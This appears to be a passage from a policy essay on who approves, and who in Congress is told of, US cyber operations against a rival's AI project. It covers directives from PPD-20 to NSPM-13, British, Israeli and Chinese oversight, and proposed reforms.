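A cyber operation probably would not require a report under the War Powers Resolution, since nobody crosses a border. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that even months of air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. On that reasoning, cyber operators in Maryland would not be in hostilities either. Sections 394 and 395 do not change the War Powers Resolution, so they do not settle whether it requires a report.

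The last two years give little reason to expect Congress to enforce the law strictly. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department* describes strikes in Venezuela and a sustained campaign against Iran, both carried out with little congressional oversight or authorisation. The Senate failed to pass a procedural resolution challenging the president's war powers in Iran. The administration has also ignored some of Congress's directions in defence law or denied that Congress could give them. Opponents of a strike on an AI project would need more success than Congress has had in checking open war.

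### Delegation from 2012 to 2026

Statutes settle who in Congress must hear about a military cyber operation. Presidential directives, most of them secret, settle who may approve one.

Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (2012) kept much of the authority over cyber operations at the White House. A proposal went from a policy committee to the deputy heads of the main departments, and then to the heads. Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff complained in Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* that "anyone could stop the process at any point". The directive's leaked text required the president's approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States.

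In 2018 Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13, which remains secret. Grynkewich explained that the president could now delegate authority for a particular mission to the defense secretary, who could pass some of it on to commanders. Other departments would still give their views, but through a process the Pentagon ran. He called this a seemingly minor distinction that "makes all the difference in the world" to speed. He also insisted that some decisions would always stay with the president.

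Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, cites a Washington Post account that the Pentagon had been able to override State Department objections to an operation without explaining why and without the White House knowing. Joe Biden's 2022 revision left the Pentagon's delegated authority in place but required it to keep the White House and the State Department informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. The revision was aimed mainly at operations that pass through the networks of third countries, where they can upset a friendly government or interfere with spying.

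In May 2025 Katie Sutton, then Trump's nominee to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, told senators that it was time to re-evaluate the 2018 authorities because cyber attacks were getting faster and AI was changing them. DiMolfetta reports in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, citing four people familiar with the matter, that officials planned to re-examine NSPM-13 alongside the national cyber strategy. The strategy, a seven-page document released in March 2026, calls for more direct responses to threats, according to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). The outcome of the re-examination is not public, so the public does not know exactly what a defense secretary can approve and what only the president can.

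Supporters of delegation argue first that it lets the military act faster. DefenseScoop's *Are DOD’s rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* quotes General Hartman's claim that NSPM-13 had increased Cyber Command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold". The military had conducted very few before 2018, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. A former military cyber official said that Cyber Command works around the clock but most civilian officials go home, so an operation that comes up on a Saturday night may have to wait until they return.

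Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's chief lawyer, argued in 2021 that when many departments can block an operation, they share in the decision without answering for the result, whereas a single named official who decides can take the blame. By his reasoning, if the State Department blocked an operation against a rival AI project and the rival then won the race, nobody at the department would have to explain the loss. But a defense secretary who made the decision could answer for a secret operation only to people who knew about it.

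The argument against delegating approval is that the person who approves an operation may never see the harm it does. A commander can measure how many machines the operation disabled, but an ambassador has to deal with the damage to relations with the country whose servers it used, and another agency's analysts lose a source. Officials fought over Operation Glowing Symphony for these reasons. Under NSPM-13, the Pentagon would have judged the objections to its own operation.

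Speed is a much weaker argument for delegating approval when the target is an AI project than when it is a hacker who may soon disappear, because a few weeks' delay usually loses little access. Lin would reserve presidential approval for the few cyber operations likely to have strategic effects, which would surely include an attack meant to stop a rival's leading AI project. Smaller operations are harder to classify, because a secretary might approve ten minor acts of interference under delegated authority that Beijing might see as one large attack. Lin's test allows for this, since he considers the combined effect of many cyber weapons, but someone has to assess the operations together.

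A shortage of people may now limit the Pentagon's cyber operations more than its rules do. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). If AI relieves that shortage, the rules on approval will matter more.

*US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the August 2026 memorandum lets private companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but not against state-directed hackers. The memorandum therefore does not provide another way to act against a rival's laboratory. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* adds that officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve any that they expect to cause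 deaths or amount to a use of force. The public thus knows more about the limits on hired companies than about the limits on the defense secretary.

### One data centre and three routes

Who approves an operation against a rival AI project, and who is told about it, depends on which organisation carries it out, even when the effect is the same. Suppose the president wants to stop work at a Chinese company's data centre for three months. The CIA could arrange for faulty equipment to reach the building, Cyber Command could disable its cooling system through the network, or the Air Force could bomb it.

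| | CIA covert action | Cyber Command operation | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The president, in a written finding | The president, or the defense secretary under delegated authority | The president, whose order passes through the defense secretary |
| Who in Congress is told | Both intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, by formal report |
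| When | Normally before it starts, but afterwards if the president withholds notice | Within 48 hours afterwards, and at a quarterly briefing | Within 48 hours of the start |
| Who can refuse | The president | The president, or the secretary if the decision is delegated | The president |
| What Congress can do | Object in private, or deny money for later stages | Question officials afterwards, or deny money for later operations | Vote to end the fighting, subject to a veto |

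The CIA route is the most covert of the three, but it gives Congress the earliest notice. At least eight legislators would normally know before the equipment arrived, and one of them might persuade the president to reconsider. Cyber Command would better suit a president who wanted to keep an operation secret from Congress as well as from China, because nobody in Congress has to be told until it is over. The choice of agency can therefore determine how much oversight an operation gets. Under the dual hat, the same foothold could be used first for espionage and then for a military operation without anyone writing a finding.

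An air strike would get the most scrutiny because it would be public within hours. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, requires notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of some other military operations. The committees would already know about the strike from the news, whether or not the section covered it. Fear of publicity might restrain a president more than any statute would, but it might also push the president towards a less visible option.

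Officials below the president risk their jobs if they refuse an order to act. If a defense secretary declined to pass the order on, the president could dismiss the secretary and find a deputy who would. Officers must disobey a plainly unlawful order, but the legality of disabling an empty data centre would be debatable.

### What Congress could do with the notice

If Cyber Command acted on a Friday evening, the written notice to the committees would be due by Sunday evening. By then the Chinese company may have found the damage, and Beijing may have decided how to respond. The notice would come from the department that ran the operation, so the committees, like the president, would be relying on that department's assessment of its own work.

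Secrecy also makes it hard for overseers to get advice. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He then sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he could not fully evaluate the programme or endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, but could do almost nothing else with what he knew.

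A senator briefed on an operation against an AI project would face harder technical questions than Rockefeller did, and could not describe the operation to the company engineers best able to answer those questions. Congress once employed scientists in its Office of Technology Assessment, but closed the office in 1995 to save money.

The committees have some expertise in cyber operations. Sutton worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee before she advised Cyber Command's chief on technology, according to DefenseScoop. People who move between the committees and the command understand the subject, but they may also share the command's view of it.

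Notice after the fact is still useful. A defense secretary who knows that senior legislators from both parties will read about an operation within days has a reason to be careful. This deterrent is weakest in the case that matters most here, because an official who believes that the rival is weeks from permanent dominance will not worry much about an unpleasant hearing.

### Britain, Israel and China

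In Britain, ministers approve operations, and Parliament has even less say beforehand than Congress does. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state, usually the foreign secretary, authorise MI6 and GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise break British law. When GCHQ hacks a computer to obtain information, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also requires a senior judge to approve the minister's warrant. An operation meant only to break the computer may not need the judge's approval.

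Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. The committee can generally examine an operation only if it has ended and is of significant national interest, unless the prime minister asks it to do so or the agencies volunteer the information. It could report afterwards on why the sabotage of an AI project had gone wrong, but could not prevent it.

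In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against the government's motion on striking Syria, and David Cameron dropped the plan. But only custom called for the vote, and Theresa May's government bombed Syrian targets in 2018 without one. Members could not vote in advance on a cyber operation that was kept secret from them.

In Israel, the cabinet or a committee of ministers must approve a war, or a military action very likely to lead to one. No detailed statute governs the Mossad. A subcommittee of the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, questions the intelligence services behind closed doors. It can press them hard, but it does not approve operations.

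The best-known Israeli refusal came from the planners. An Israeli television investigation in 2012 reported that Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, had ordered the armed forces in 2010 to prepare for a possible strike on Iran within a short time. Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, objected. Dagan reportedly said that the order could lead to an illegal war, because only the cabinet could decide on one. According to Barak, however, Ashkenazi had said that the armed forces were not ready. In both accounts, two senior officers held back civilians who were more eager to act, which is nearly the reverse of Berlin in 1914. The rule about the cabinet also gave Dagan grounds to object, even though the cabinet had not met.

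China has no outside check of this kind. Xi Jinping has the final word in the Central Military Commission. Political officers serve alongside commanders throughout the armed forces, mainly to keep them loyal to the Communist Party. The legislature, the National People's Congress, formally elects the commission's chairman, but it meets in full for only a week or two each year and has never acted as an independent check on him. The Ministry of State Security is formally part of the government but answers to the party.

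A Chinese cyber commander who attacked an American AI project without Xi's consent would be taking an enormous risk. In that narrow sense, civilian control in China is very strong. But nobody outside the leadership could question a decision Xi wanted to make, and people inside have reason to keep quiet. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025 during a long purge of senior officers. An officer who has watched colleagues disappear may hesitate to tell Xi that an operation will fail, or that an American project is less advanced than he fears.

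### Proposed reforms

Several proposals would change who must approve a cyber operation. Lin wants the government to explain publicly, with examples, which operations need the president's explicit approval. He would include any that could affect a rival's control of its nuclear weapons, and attacks on a rival's main AI project could be added. This would take little effort and would prevent a defense secretary from interpreting a vague delegation of authority too broadly, but it would not restrain a president who wanted to attack. It would also show other states roughly what the Pentagon can do without the president's approval, and they might read the list as a guide to which attacks Washington takes seriously.

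The government could also bring back the Obama-era review for this small class of operations, so that the State Department and the other intelligence agencies would see a plan before anyone carried it out. Corn's complaint about accountability would apply again. An early review would meet the complaint about speed, since officials can study a contingency plan for months before a crisis. However, each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the plan can change after the review if the target replaces its equipment.

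Others want the process to move faster. Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, told DefenseScoop that the present rules are "holding us back" against China. Tom Wingfield, a former Pentagon cyber official now at RAND, suggests using AI to keep senior officials informed and to build limits into operations, so that commanders spend less time waiting for permission. That may suit routine work against hackers, but saving an hour matters little when planning an attack on a nuclear power's most valued technology, and senior officials would also have to check any automated summary they relied on.

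Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act in 2021. It would have cut the 60-day limit to 20 days, automatically cut off funding for unauthorised hostilities, and defined hostilities to include lethal or potentially lethal force that the military uses from a distance. The bill did not pass, and it probably would not have covered a cyber operation that ruined a data centre without endangering anyone. Congress could close that gap by requiring the Pentagon to tell the eight congressional leaders before it attacks another state's AI project, as the CIA normally must. The Pentagon would object that any of the eight could leak the plan, and a president could still claim an emergency.

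Legislators who learned of an operation in time would also need help understanding it. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. A few engineers with security clearances and experience training large models could tell the committees whether a claimed three-month delay to a rival project was plausible. AI companies pay such engineers far more than Congress does, and many would want to return to the industry afterwards, which would give them an interest in how Chinese competitors fare.

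War on the Rocks expresses more confidence in the powers Congress already has. Congress cannot by itself force a disobedient administration to follow a statute, but it can withhold money, hold hearings and, as a last resort, impeach. Those powers work slowly and need a majority willing to oppose the president. They may be most useful against a sabotage option years before any crisis, when the Pentagon asks for money to build one and the committees can still demand a milder plan alongside it.
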